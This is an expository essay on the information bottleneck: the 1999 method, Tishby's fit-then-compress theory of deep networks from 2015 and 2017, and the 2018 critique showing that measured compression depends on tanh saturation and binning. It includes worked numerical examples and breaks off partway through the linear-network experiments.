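# The information bottleneck theory of deep learning and what its history suggests for natural latents

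## The information bottleneck method of 1999 and the ideas it rests on

The information bottleneck is a method for summarising data. Given an observed variable X and a variable Y to predict, it defines a good summary T of X as one that keeps few bits about X and still predicts Y well. *The information bottleneck method* (Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek, 1999) presented it as a general tool. In 2015 and 2017 Tishby and other co-authors turned it into a theory of how deep neural networks learn, and from 2018 other researchers challenged the evidence for that theory. Natural latents is a newer theory, in the same mathematical language, about when different minds would arrive at the same concepts. The older theory's difficulties could recur in natural latents if they came from the shared mathematics rather than from particular claims about networks.

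A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and passes each sum through a fixed nonlinear function, called an activation function. Without this nonlinear step, a stack of layers would be no more powerful than a single layer. The activation function tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1 and levels off at both ends, so it is called saturating. ReLU outputs zero for negative numbers and leaves positive ones unchanged, so it doesn't level off for large inputs. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations, or its representation of that input. Training usually runs by stochastic gradient descent, in which the program takes a small random batch of examples, works out which small change to each weight would reduce the error on that batch, makes those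 changes, and repeats with another batch. One pass through the training data is an epoch. The aim is generalisation, meaning good performance on examples not used in training. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, noted that no comprehensive theory explained why deep networks work as well as they do, which is what the bottleneck theory tried to explain.

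### Measuring information

The entropy of a variable is the average number of bits it takes to report its value with the best possible code:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads one time in ten has an entropy of 0.469 bits, because someone who always guesses tails will usually be right. Conditional entropy, H(X|T) = −Σ p(x,t) log₂ p(x|t), is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, for someone who knows T. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

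I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T)

The mutual information between X and T is the average number of bits you learn about X from knowing T. It is symmetric, so you learn exactly as much about T, on average, from knowing X.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two probability distributions over the same values. D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)] is the number of extra bits per message needed to encode data from p with a code designed for q. It is zero only when p and q are identical, and D(p‖q) generally differs from D(q‖p), so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Mutual information is the KL divergence between the joint distribution p(x,y) and the product p(x)p(y), so it measures how far two variables are from being independent (Strouse and Schwab, 2016, *The deterministic information bottleneck*).

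Alomrani (2021), in *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory and its Applications to Deep Learning*, points out that mutual information does not change under any one-to-one relabelling of either variable. Rescaling X, shuffling its values or scrambling it with a reversible cipher leaves I(X;Y) unchanged. Mutual information therefore does not measure how hard it would be to extract the information.

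Now suppose that T depends on X, perhaps with some random noise added, and has no other access to Y. Information theorists write this as a chain, Y – X – T. The data-processing inequality then guarantees that I(T;Y) ≤ I(X;Y): processing X cannot create information about Y. The reason is a piece of bookkeeping. For such a chain,

I(X;Y) = I(T;Y) + I(X;Y|T)

where the last term, a conditional mutual information, is what X could still tell you about Y once you knew T. That term cannot be negative. The same argument run from the other end gives I(T;Y) ≤ I(X;T), so a summary cannot hold more bits about Y than it holds about X.

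### Summaries that lose nothing

When the leftover term I(X;Y|T) is zero, T is a sufficient statistic, meaning it keeps all the information X contains about Y. TU Berlin's *Fundamental Inequalities* states that the data-processing inequality holds with equality exactly when T is sufficient.

The standard example of a sufficient statistic, which Xie uses in lecture notes on information theory, is the number of heads in a series of tosses of a coin with unknown bias. Given k heads in n tosses, every arrangement of those heads is equally likely whatever the bias, so the order gives no further information about the bias. For ten tosses, using the count reduces 1,024 possible sequences to 11 possible values.

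Sufficiency alone is a weak requirement, since the full sequence of tosses is also sufficient, and so is the pair "heads in the first five tosses, heads in the last five". A minimal sufficient statistic is one you can compute from any other sufficient statistic, which makes it the smallest summary that keeps all the information about the coin's bias. The count of heads is minimal, and you can compute it from the pair or from the full sequence, for example. The pair isn't minimal, because you can't compute it from the count.

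If X has finitely many possible values, the minimal sufficient statistic puts two values x and x′ in the same group exactly when p(y|x) = p(y|x′), that is, when they lead to the same forecast of Y. In real data, hardly any two photographs lead to exactly the same probabilities over labels, so this rule merges almost nothing. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy point out that the dimension of a sufficient statistic grows with the sample size unless the data come from the exponential family, a class of distributions that includes coin tosses. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review, states that most distributions lack exact minimal sufficient statistics and that this led Tishby to the bottleneck.

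### The bottleneck problem

In 1999, Tishby and colleagues stated a different motive and mentioned sufficient statistics only in passing. They started from rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that deals with lossy compression. In that theory, an engineer first picks a distortion function d(x,t), which scores how bad it is to let t stand in for x. The theory then gives the smallest rate I(X;T), in bits per message, that keeps the average distortion below a chosen limit.

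Tishby and colleagues objected to picking a distortion function, because an arbitrary one amounts to an arbitrary decision about which features matter. In speech, for example, a transcript has orders of magnitude less entropy than the sound wave, so someone who cares only about the words can compress much further than someone who wants the sound. But nobody knows the right distortion function for an acoustic signal. Tishby and colleagues instead defined relevance with a second variable, Y. The relevant part of a recording is the words if Y is the transcript, and the voice if Y is the speaker's name.

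The information bottleneck problem is then to choose a rule p(t|x) for turning inputs into summaries, possibly with some randomness, that minimises

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

I(X;T) is the number of bits the summary T keeps about the input X, and I(T;Y) is the number it keeps about Y. The aim is to keep the first low and the second high. The number β sets how many bits about X are worth keeping to gain one bit about Y. At β = 0, the best summary lumps every input together, and as β grows without limit, the summary becomes as detailed as predicting Y requires.

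Tishby and colleagues derived the form that any optimal rule must take:

p(t|x) = [p(t) / Z(x,β)] · exp(−β D[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|t)])

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. An input x is likely to go to a summary t if t is already common and the forecast of Y from t is close to the forecast from x. The result is a soft clustering of inputs by what they predict about Y.

The KL divergence D[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|t)] plays the role that the distortion function plays in rate-distortion theory, and Tishby, Pereira and Bialek emphasized that they had not assumed it anywhere. But it follows from their choice of mutual information with Y as the measure of relevance. For a summary T made from X alone, the average of this divergence equals I(X;Y|T), the information about Y that the summary loses. Their method removed the need to choose a new distortion function for every application, but required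 a choice of Y instead.

The formula is circular, since p(y|t) on the right depends on the rule p(t|x) on the left. So the method starts with a guessed rule, computes p(t) and p(y|t) from it, uses those to compute a better rule, and repeats. Tishby and colleagues proved that the procedure converges, but not that it finds the best solution overall. Strouse and Schwab reported that in practice the starting guess did not seem to matter.

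Two assumptions in the 1999 set-up are easy to miss. First, the summary T is computed from X, and Tishby and colleagues warned in a footnote against reading it as a hidden variable that produced X and Y. Second, they took the joint distribution p(x,y) as known, and left the problem of estimating it from a sample outside the scope of their paper. That omission was tolerable for the small tables of words and documents in early applications, but it is a large one for images. The bound on the estimation error that Alomrani quotes gives some idea why, since it grows in proportion to the number of values T can take.

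### The curve, and a noisy bit

For each budget of R bits on I(X;T) there is a highest achievable I(T;Y). Plotting one against the other gives the bottleneck curve. Asoodeh and Calmon (2020), in *Bottleneck Problems*, proved its main properties: it starts at zero, never rises above R or above I(X;Y), and is concave, so each further bit about X buys less about Y. The slope at any point is 1/β. The curve reaches its ceiling I(X;Y) at the minimal sufficient statistic, and everything to the left of that point is a summary that gives up some information about Y in return for being smaller. (Papers differ on where they put β. Asoodeh and Calmon attach it to I(X;T), so their β is the reciprocal of the one above.)

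They also traced the problem to the 1970s, when information theorists used the same optimisation to prove that certain things are impossible. Aaron Wyner and Jacob Ziv solved the case where X and Y are both single bits, which is small enough to work by hand.

Let X be a fair coin toss, recorded as 0 or 1, and let Y be a copy of X that is wrong with probability 0.1. Knowing Y leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about X, so I(X;Y) = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. The obvious summary of X is X itself, which takes 1 bit and contains 0.531 bits of information about Y.

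A worse copy of X turns out to be better value. Let T be X flipped with probability 0.2. Then T disagrees with Y whenever exactly one of the two flips happens, which has probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. Writing h(p) for the entropy of a coin with bias p, the cost is I(X;T) = 1 − h(0.2) = 0.278 bits and the benefit is I(T;Y) = 1 − h(0.26) = 0.173 bits. That is 0.62 bits about Y for each bit about X, against 0.53 for the perfect copy. Wyner and Ziv's formula, which Asoodeh and Calmon restate, implies that for a fair bit no summary beats this kind of symmetric noise, so varying the flip probability of T traces the whole curve:

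| Chance that T differs from X | I(X;T), bits | I(T;Y), bits | Bits about Y per bit about X | β at which this T is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.531 | 0.531 | only as β → ∞ |
| 0.05 | 0.714 | 0.416 | 0.583 | 2.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.531 | 0.320 | 0.602 | 1.81 |
| 0.2 | 0.278 | 0.173 | 0.623 | 1.66 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | – | any β up to 1.56 |

The ratio of T's information about Y to its information about X rises as T gets noisier, but it never exceeds (1 − 2 × 0.1)² = 0.64, the slope of the curve at the origin. Each bit about X therefore gives at most 0.64 bits about Y, so keeping any information about X is worthwhile only if 0.64β is greater than 1. When β is below 1/0.64, about 1.56, the best summary is a T that is the same whatever X is.

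Wu, Fischer and colleagues (2019) studied this threshold in general in *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck*. When β is at most 1, the empty summary is always optimal, because I(T;Y) can never exceed I(X;T). The exact threshold above 1 depends on the data. They trained neural networks on an approximate version of the bottleneck objective to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, after flipping 20% of the training labels at random. The networks did no better than guessing for every β below 3.25, and accuracy rose sharply just above it. For an evenly split bit with 20% noise, the formula gives a threshold of 1/0.36, or about 2.78. Wu and colleagues note that a model's limited capacity acts like additional uncertainty about Y, so one would expect the observed threshold to be higher.

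The method also fails when there is no noise. If Y is an exact copy of X, every bit about X is a bit about Y, so the curve is a straight line of slope 1 and the threshold falls to β = 1. The best summary is empty when β is below 1 and a perfect copy of X when β is above 1. At exactly 1, these two tie with everything in between, so no value of β picks out an intermediate summary. *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (Kolchinsky and Tracey, 2018) showed that the same failure occurs whenever Y is a function of X, and approximately when Y is nearly a function of X. This is a problem for machine learning, where many classification tasks give each input a single correct label.

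### What the cost term counts

*On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020) describes the original choice of I(X;T) as the measure of a summary's size as resting more on intuition than on the solution of a well-posed problem. A problem called remote source coding later gave the choice a firmer justification. In this problem, one person sees only X, a noisy version of a source Y, and sends a message to another person, who must give a probability for each possible value of Y. The second person receives a penalty of log(1/p), where p is the probability they gave to the true value. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy show that the lowest message rate that keeps the average penalty within a given limit is exactly the solution of the bottleneck problem.

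Asoodeh and Calmon point out that this justification applies only when the sender encodes a long run of independent samples together. Storing a summary of a single input takes space closer to the entropy H(T). In the noisy-bit example, the noisy copy carries 0.278 bits of information about the original, but it is 0 or 1 with equal odds, so storing it takes a full bit.

Tishby and colleagues had considered the entropy of the codebook in 1999 and remarked that it "normally is not what we want to minimize". Strouse and Schwab thought that often it is, and proposed the deterministic information bottleneck, which minimises

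H(T) − β I(T;Y)

The two objectives differ by H(T|X), the randomness in the step from X to T. The 1999 objective doesn't penalize that randomness, so adding noise to a summary can improve the result. Strouse and Schwab's objective does penalize it, and the solutions they derived are hard clusterings, which always assign a given input to the same summary. On the noisy bit this leaves only two candidates, a perfect copy at 1 bit and an empty summary at 0 bits, and the copy is better once β exceeds 1/0.531, about 1.88. The deterministic method therefore keeps nothing for β between 1.56 and 1.88, where the original method keeps a noisy trace of X.

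## The claims of 2015 and 2017: networks fit first, then compress

Tishby connected the bottleneck to neural networks in 2014, after reading a paper by the physicists David Schwab and Pankaj Mehta. They had shown that one deep-learning algorithm, in a particular case, works exactly like renormalization, a technique physicists use to describe a system at a coarser scale by averaging over its details. According to Quanta Magazine's 2017 news report *New Theory Cracks Open the Black Box of Deep Learning*, Tishby thought the algorithm and renormalization were both instances of a broader idea. *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Tishby and Zaslavsky, 2015) then set out, without experiments, what each layer of a network ought to do if the bottleneck were the goal of learning.

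### A network as a chain of summaries

In a simple network, each layer receives only the output of the layer before it. Write T₁, T₂ and so on for the activations of successive layers, and Ŷ for the network's prediction. The data-processing inequality then applies at every step:

I(X;Y) ≥ I(T₁;Y) ≥ I(T₂;Y) ≥ … ≥ I(Ŷ;Y)

H(X) ≥ I(X;T₁) ≥ I(X;T₂) ≥ … ≥ I(X;Ŷ)

If an early layer discards information about the label, no later layer can recover it. A layer can safely discard all other information, which is nearly all the information in a photograph of a dog.

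Tishby and Zaslavsky treated a whole layer as one variable and gave it two coordinates. In the later papers, these are I(X;T) on the horizontal axis and I(T;Y) on the vertical. This plot is the information plane, and drawing the bottleneck curve on it shows how far each layer falls short of the curve. Mutual information does not change under reversible relabelling, so networks with quite different weights can occupy the same points, which makes it possible to compare different designs.

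In this picture, every layer of the ideal network lies on the curve, with deeper layers at smaller values of β. As β changes, the optimal summary occasionally changes its structure, for instance when one cluster of inputs splits into two. Tishby and Zaslavsky conjectured that the best positions for layers come just after such changes. The data alone would then determine the right number of layers.

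Tishby and Zaslavsky saw no reason to expect existing training methods to reach this ideal. They called for new algorithms based on the bottleneck and suggested that getting closer to the curve would require randomness in the step from one layer to the next. Two years later, Tishby claimed that ordinary training brought ordinary networks to this ideal without new algorithms or randomness between layers.

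### The 2017 experiment

The evidence came from *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017). Shwartz-Ziv's doctoral thesis, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), which Tishby supervised, reprints a revised version of the paper with the details of the set-up.

They chose a task small enough to list every input. Each input is a string of 12 binary digits representing a pattern of points on a sphere, so there are 4,096 inputs, all equally likely. The label is 0 or 1, and about half the inputs have label 1. To set the label, they computed a quantity that stays the same when the pattern is rotated and passed it through a steep threshold, so that the input almost completely determines the label. I(X;Y) is about 0.99 bits out of a possible 1. Rotations sort the 4,096 patterns into 64 groups, and all patterns in a group have the same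 probability of label 1. The group therefore predicts the label as well as the full input does, and specifying it takes at most 6 bits instead of 12.

The networks were tiny and fully connected, with tanh units in the hidden layers (those between input and output) and a similar S-shaped function at the output. Stochastic gradient descent minimised the cross-entropy loss, which is the log(1/p) penalty from remote source coding, averaged over the training examples. Nothing in the loss rewarded simplicity. The paper's text gives up to seven layers with 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 units, but the caption to one of the 2017 plots gives 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 and 1. The caption's list fits the 282 connections that Quanta Magazine reported (120 + 80 + 48 + 24 + 8 + 2). In the main experiment, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained on a random 85% of the patterns, about 3,480 of them, and repeated this 50 times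 with new starting weights and a new training sample.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby estimated mutual information by binning. They divided the range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal intervals and recorded only the interval into which each unit's activation fell, so the state of a ten-unit layer was a list of ten interval numbers. They ran all 4,096 inputs through the network and tallied which inputs produced which states.

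A network with fixed weights gives the same state every time it receives the same input, so H(T|X) is zero and the estimate of I(X;T) is the entropy of the binned states. If each of the 4,096 inputs lands in its own state, the estimate is 12 bits. If two inputs land in the same state, the estimate counts the difference between them as lost, even though their activations may differ slightly. This problem later led critics to question the measured quantity itself. For I(T;Y), Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby used the true label probabilities of all the inputs, so the estimate reflects performance on the whole task, including patterns the network had not trained on.

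In the plots, the first layers of the untrained networks kept most of the information about both input and label, while the deep, narrow layers had already lost much of the input's information about the label. In the first few hundred epochs of training, I(T;Y) rose in every layer. I(X;T) then fell slowly for most of the remaining training, which ran to thousands of epochs. The 50 networks followed similar paths and ended close to one another.

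With only 5% of the patterns (about 205) used for training, the early rise in information looked the same, but the layers then lost information about the label as well as the input. The revised paper attributes this mainly to compression, which simplified the layers too much, and suggests stopping training early.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby also checked whether the trained layers lay on the bottleneck curve. They put each layer's predictions p(y|t) into the 1999 formula for the optimal rule and found the β at which that rule best matched the layer. The layers lay very near the curve, with β falling from layer to layer. This is less informative than it sounds, because the label was almost a function of the input, and Kolchinsky and Tracey found that β hardly distinguishes one summary from another in that case.

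Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby concluded from these results that training has a fitting phase and then a compression phase, that networks generalise because they compress, and that the noise in stochastic gradient descent causes the compression. Each of these claims has a different kind of support.

### Two phases

The two-phase claim is an observation. Fitting is unsurprising because the cross-entropy loss is the conditional entropy H(Y|T) for the last layer plus a penalty for poor use of the layer's information. Reducing the loss therefore tends to reduce H(Y|T), which raises I(T;Y). Compression was surprising because no term in the training objective rewards it.

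How general the result is depends on whether other networks behave like a small tanh network with 4,096 possible inputs. Tishby and Shwartz-Ziv soon tried MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. Quanta Magazine reported that a network with 330,000 connections showed the same two phases, with an even sharper transition between them. The thesis contains a similar run with layers of 500, 250, 100, 50 and 20 units, again using tanh and an estimate from binning. In 2018 other researchers reported that the compression phase disappeared when they replaced tanh with ReLU.

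The thesis does include a ReLU network, a 32-layer image classifier trained on small photographs from the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 datasets. The network was too large for Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues to estimate mutual information, so they calculated an upper bound on it and showed that the bound fell during training. An upper bound can fall while the mutual information stays the same, so this is much weaker evidence than the tanh plots.

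### From compression to generalisation

The 2015 paper first argued that compression helps a network with new examples. In 2010, Tishby had proved with Shamir and Sabato that if T takes K distinct values, the error in estimating I(T;Y) from n examples is at most of the order of K/√n, multiplied by the number of possible labels. This bound doesn't depend on the number of possible inputs, so a summary with fewer values needs fewer examples, however complicated the raw data.

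Tishby and Zaslavsky then approximated K by 2^I(X;T), the effective number of values when some are much more common than others. This makes the bound depend exponentially on I(X;T), and they concluded, "Compression is thus necessary for generalization."

A sharper version appears in a 2019 paper with Amichai Painsky, which forms a chapter of the thesis. With m training examples, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the typical gap between the loss on the training examples and the expected loss satisfies

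gap² ≤ [2^I(X;T) + log(2/δ)] / 2m

Counting classifiers is one way to explain the numerator. If T has K values and the classifier answers yes or no for each, there are 2^K possible classifiers. By a standard result, when you pick one of N rules using m examples, the squared gap is at most roughly log N divided by 2m, which here is K/2m. Replacing K with 2^I(X;T) gives the formula.

Each bit of compression halves the main term, so M bits are worth as much as multiplying the training set by 2^M. Take 3,480 examples and ignore the δ term. At 12 bits the bound allows a gap of about 0.77, which guarantees almost nothing if the loss runs from 0 to 1. At 6 bits it allows about 0.10. (The theorem is about inputs with very many components, so for a 12-digit input these numbers only illustrate the scaling.)

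Shwartz-Ziv presents this as a theorem with a proof, assuming that the input has many components with only local dependence between them and that no label is ever certain. Applying the theorem to a trained network requires more than it proves, and the 2019 paper includes two caveats about this. First, a network learns its summary T from the same examples that the bound counts, which can lead to considerable overfitting. The paper's answer is that the diffusion phase of training prevents this. Second, when I(T;Y) is low, exponentially many random summaries have the same I(X;T), so the formula seems to undercount the possibilities. The paper's answer is that training almost never encounters most of them. Neither answer is proved, and the first relies on an account of gradient noise that is itself in question.

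The formula also doesn't support the word "necessary". The bound limits how badly a compressed network can do on new examples, but it gives no useful limit for an uncompressed network, which could still generalise well for some other reason. So at best the theorem shows that compression is sufficient for a small generalisation gap.

The experiments also do not settle whether compression helps. In the runs with 85% of the data, information about the label kept rising while the layers compressed, but Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby did not block compression in some networks to see whether those networks did worse. In the runs with 5% of the data, compression went along with worse performance on the full task, although the bound implies that compression is most valuable when the training set is small.

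### From gradient noise to compression

The weight updates in stochastic gradient descent vary from batch to batch. For each layer, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby compared the size of the average gradient with its standard deviation across batches. In the early phase of training, which they called drift, the average is much larger than the standard deviation and the weights move steadily in one direction. Once the training error is small, the average shrinks below the standard deviation and the weights move more or less at random, a phase they called diffusion.

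The switch from drift to diffusion came at about the same point in training as the switch from fitting to compression. The revised paper also reports experiments with different batch sizes. Changing the batch size moved both switches, and their times were roughly linearly related. This is good evidence that the two events are connected, though it does not show which causes which, or whether both follow from the training error levelling off.

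The 2017 explanation starts from the physics of diffusion. If the weights move at random and the only constraint is that training error stays low, their distribution should spread out until it has as much entropy as that constraint allows. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby inferred that this also maximises H(X|T) and therefore minimises I(X;T), since H(X) is fixed.

Only the last of these steps is exact. The spreading of the weights is a reasonable physical model, but Shwartz-Ziv notes that they may never settle into a stable distribution if the noise is stronger in some directions than in others, as Chaudhari and Soatto had argued. The inference about H(X|T) does not follow, because the entropy of the weights measures uncertainty about which network training will produce, while H(X|T) measures uncertainty about the input given the activations of one particular network. Random weights do not by themselves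 destroy information, since a random square matrix is almost always invertible. The 2017 paper deferred the rigorous analysis.

The 2019 paper was meant to supply it. It splits a layer's weights after drift into w\*, the values at the end of the drift phase, and δw, the random movement accumulated since. The next layer then receives two sums, w\*·T and δw·T, plus a little measurement noise. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues proved that for very wide layers, under conditions on the weights and activations, these two sums behave like independent Gaussian variables. They then treated the first as a signal and the second as noise on the line, which bounds the information passing between the layers by

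½ Σ log(1 + Aᵢ/λᵢ)

Here Aᵢ is the strength of the signal in direction i and λᵢ is the strength of the accumulated random movement in that direction. As diffusion continues, λᵢ grows in the directions that don't affect the loss, and the terms for those directions shrink towards zero. The expectation that λᵢ grows only in those directions comes from other researchers' measurements of gradients, not from the proof.

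Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues described the result as a rigorous proof that diffusion causes compression whatever the activation function. However, the derivation requires the next layer to depend on T only through w\*·T, with δw·T acting as noise unrelated to the input. That would be right if the network drew a new δw for every input, but in a trained network δw is fixed. δw·T is then another weighted sum of the same activations, and whatever it adds to the next layer is further information about T. Shwartz-Ziv grants that a network with fixed weights is in principle deterministic and argues that diffusion makes a large one "effectively stochastic". But the theorem about Gaussian sums shows only that δw·T looks statistically like noise, and someone who knows the weights can still calculate it exactly.

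The same analysis implied that if each layer only has to compress a little further than the one before, K layers should cut training time by a factor of K^(1/α). Here α describes how fast the weights diffuse and is at most 0.5, so the saving should be at least quadratic in the number of layers. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained networks with one to five hidden layers on the 4,096-input task, and the deeper networks reached good accuracy in far fewer epochs. The fitted α was 0.55, which gives an exponent of 1.8, slightly below the predicted minimum of 2.

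They suggested that if most of training is random wandering, a simpler and less computationally demanding procedure might replace gradient descent during the wandering phase. They also considered it meaningless to interpret individual weights or neurons, because many networks with nearly uncorrelated weights end at the same point on the information plane.

### Reception

The theory became widely known through a video of a talk Tishby gave in Berlin in 2017. Geoffrey Hinton emailed him that it was "very rare nowadays to hear a talk with a really original idea" that might answer a major puzzle. Quanta Magazine also quoted Alex Alemi of Google Research, who was already building training methods on the bottleneck and thought it could help people both understand and design networks. Kyle Cranmer, a particle physicist, said that as a general principle of learning it "somehow smells right". That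 November, the blog post *Opening the black box of deep neural networks via information – part I* (2017) called the excitement fully justified and valued the paper for offering a theory, a study of training based on it, and hints for faster training. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy's 2020 tutorial still called the theory a "bold" paradigm.

Engineers had built deep networks largely by trial and error. The theory was appealing because it offered a single quantity, measured in bits, that anyone could in principle compute for any layer of any network and compare with a theoretical limit. It also seemed to explain several puzzles at once, including why networks generalise without explicit constraints to keep them simple and why depth helps.

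Tishby told Quanta Magazine that "the most important part of learning is actually forgetting", and that the theory completely characterised which problems can be learned. He said these were problems such as vision and speech, where one can remove noise from the input without harming the classification. Problems where every digit matters, such as breaking codes, could not be learned. After the MNIST runs he was "completely convinced" that the phenomenon was general.

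Brenden Lake, a psychologist who studies how people learn handwritten characters, called the work an important step. But he saw no equivalent of the two phases in children, who can learn a new letter from one example. Andrew Saxe, then at Harvard, pointed out that researchers stop training some very large networks early, so these networks do not go through a long compression phase, yet they still seem to generalise well. Tishby replied that the networks Saxe's group had analysed differed from standard designs, and that the bottleneck bound still described their generalisation better than other methods did.

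## The 2018 challenge: compression depended on the activation function

*On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (Saxe, Bansal and colleagues, 2018) concluded that none of the theory's three claims (two phases, generalisation through compression, compression through gradient noise) holds in general. Saxe and six colleagues had the critique under anonymous review at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, by November 2017. The blog that had welcomed Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's paper covered the critique a week later in a post of the same title (2017) and called it an important update. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) published a revised version in a physics journal. Two of the critics, Kolchinsky and Tracey, also showed how the bottleneck fails when labels contain no noise.

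### The same network with ReLU

They began with the code that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had supplied, and trained the same kind of network on the same 4,096 patterns. They used the layer widths given in the text of the 2017 paper and a random batch of 256 examples for each training step. With 30 bins per unit, they reproduced the fitting and compression seen in the 2017 information plane.

Then they replaced tanh with ReLU in the hidden layers. ReLU has no upper limit, so its outputs have no natural range to divide into bins. After training, they found the smallest and largest activations that any unit had reached and divided that range into 100 equal bins. I(X;T) now rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. Only the output layer, whose two units still used an S-shaped activation function, compressed. Both networks did well on test patterns, so the ReLU network had not failed to learn.

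This result might have been a quirk of a tiny network or of binning, so they also trained larger networks on MNIST, with 784 inputs (one per pixel), hidden layers of 1,024, 20, 20 and 20 units, and 10 outputs. For these they used a method of Kolchinsky and Tracey's that needs no bins. It treats the activations for each image as the centre of a small Gaussian cloud, with variance 0.1, and uses the distances between centres to bound how much the clouds overlap. The more the clouds overlap, the less a point in one reveals about which image it belongs to. The tanh network compressed, and the ReLU network again compressed only in its output layer. The method took a lot of computation, so each MNIST result comes from a single training run.

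They also applied the same method to two more activation functions on the 4,096 patterns, averaging over 50 runs. Softsign, x/(1 + |x|), levels off at both ends but more gradually than tanh, and it produced milder compression. Softplus, a smoothed version of ReLU, produced none. With a third kind of estimator, based on the distance from each activation to its nearest neighbours, information again fell in several tanh layers but in no ReLU layer. The more sharply a function levels off at both ends, the more compression they found, whichever way they measured it.

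This counts against the claim that training in general has a fitting phase and a compression phase. ReLU was often the standard choice, so the compression phase was absent in networks like those people used in practice.

### One neuron, worked through

Saxe and colleagues explained the difference with a model small enough to solve exactly. The input x is a single number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. One hidden neuron multiplies it by a weight w and outputs tanh(wx). To measure information as in 2017, they sorted the output into 30 equal bins between −1 and 1 and let T be the bin's label.

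The neuron is deterministic, so the estimate is again just the entropy of the bin label:

I(X;T) = H(T) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability that the output lands in bin i, which has edges bᵢ and bᵢ₊₁. Because tanh is increasing, this is the probability that x lies between tanh⁻¹(bᵢ)/w and tanh⁻¹(bᵢ₊₁)/w, which we can calculate exactly from the normal distribution of x.

The top bin starts at 14/15, and tanh reaches 14/15 when its input is 1.68. So the output lands in one of the two end bins whenever wx is above 1.68 or below −1.68. This happens for 9% of inputs at w = 1 and 87% at w = 10, where x only has to be more than 0.168 away from zero. The third column below shows the formula's result for a range of weights. The last column shows the same calculation for a ReLU neuron, with bins of the same width (1/15) continuing upwards as far as necessary.

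| Weight w | Outputs in the two end bins (tanh) | I(X;T) for tanh, bits | I(X;T) for ReLU, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 4.6 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 9% | 4.9 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 40% | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 74% | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 87% | 2.0 | 5.1 |
| 100 | 99% | 1.2 | 6.8 |

When w is small, the outputs crowd into the few bins around zero and the estimate is low. Near w = 1 they spread almost evenly over all 30 bins, and the estimate almost reaches its ceiling of log₂ 30, or 4.9 bits. As w grows further, the outputs pile up at the two ends, and the estimate falls toward 1 bit because the bin shows little more than which end an output is at. With ReLU, the negative half of the inputs gives zero, but the positive half spreads over more and more bins as w grows, so each doubling of w eventually adds about half a bit.

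So as w increases, the estimate rises and then falls, as in the 2017 plots, even though nothing else changes and the model has no labels, training data or error to reduce. The neuron loses no information about x, because tanh is one-to-one, so the exact output determines x at every weight in the table.

Training makes the weights of a tanh network grow. Near zero, tanh is almost a straight line, so a network with small weights can compute little more than a linear function of its input. To learn anything else, it needs weights large enough to push some units onto the curved and flat parts of tanh. Saxe and colleagues found that the weights grew in their networks, and that the activations in the last three layers of the tanh network ended up in the top and bottom bins. They suggested that this saturation could also explain why training slows down during compression, because saturated units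 pass back very little of the error signal. The diffusion theory had attributed the slowdown to random wandering.

A falling estimate is not evidence that a network has sorted its inputs usefully, because the estimate also falls in the one-neuron model, where no sorting occurs. Saturation might still go along with useful sorting in a trained network, since the labels affect which inputs end up at which end of the activation function's range.

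The result also depends on where the bin edges go. Saxe and colleagues tried spacing the edges evenly in wx, the input to tanh, instead of in its output, so the output bins are narrower near −1 and 1. With those edges, the estimate for the single neuron keeps rising with w, and most layers of the full tanh network stop compressing. They also tried bins as fine as the computer's arithmetic, which distinguishes roughly 2³² values per unit. The estimate for most layers then stayed at 12 bits, enough to identify each of the 4,096 inputs. Compression appeared only in the last and smallest layers near the end of training, once tanh was so saturated that distinct outputs rounded to the same number.

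The ReLU column is as suspect as the tanh column. It rises because the bins stay the same width while the outputs spread out, and if the bins widened in proportion to w, the estimate would not change. So the ReLU experiments refute the claim that measured compression is general, but they don't show that ReLU networks take in increasing information about their inputs. Saxe and colleagues point out that without noise, the true mutual information between a continuous input and a layer is generally infinite, so every finite estimate depends on bins or noise that the network itself doesn't have.

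### Compression and generalisation come apart

A layer could also compress without saturating, by ignoring some directions of the input or by having several units come to do the same thing. A single neuron with a single input can't do either, so Saxe and colleagues turned to deep linear networks, in which each unit outputs a weighted sum of its inputs. When the network's inputs are normally distributed, so are the activations, and adding Gaussian noise of variance 1 for the measurement gives an exact formula for I(X;T) without binning.

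They generated the data with a "teacher", a linear function with random weights plus random noise as strong as the signal, and trained a "student" network to imitate it. The student had 100 inputs, one hidden layer of 100 units and a single output, and it learned from 100 examples. Since they knew the teacher's weights, they could also calculate the student's error on new data exactly. The student generalised well, and I(X;T) never fell. A student with five hidden layers of 50 units didn't compress either.

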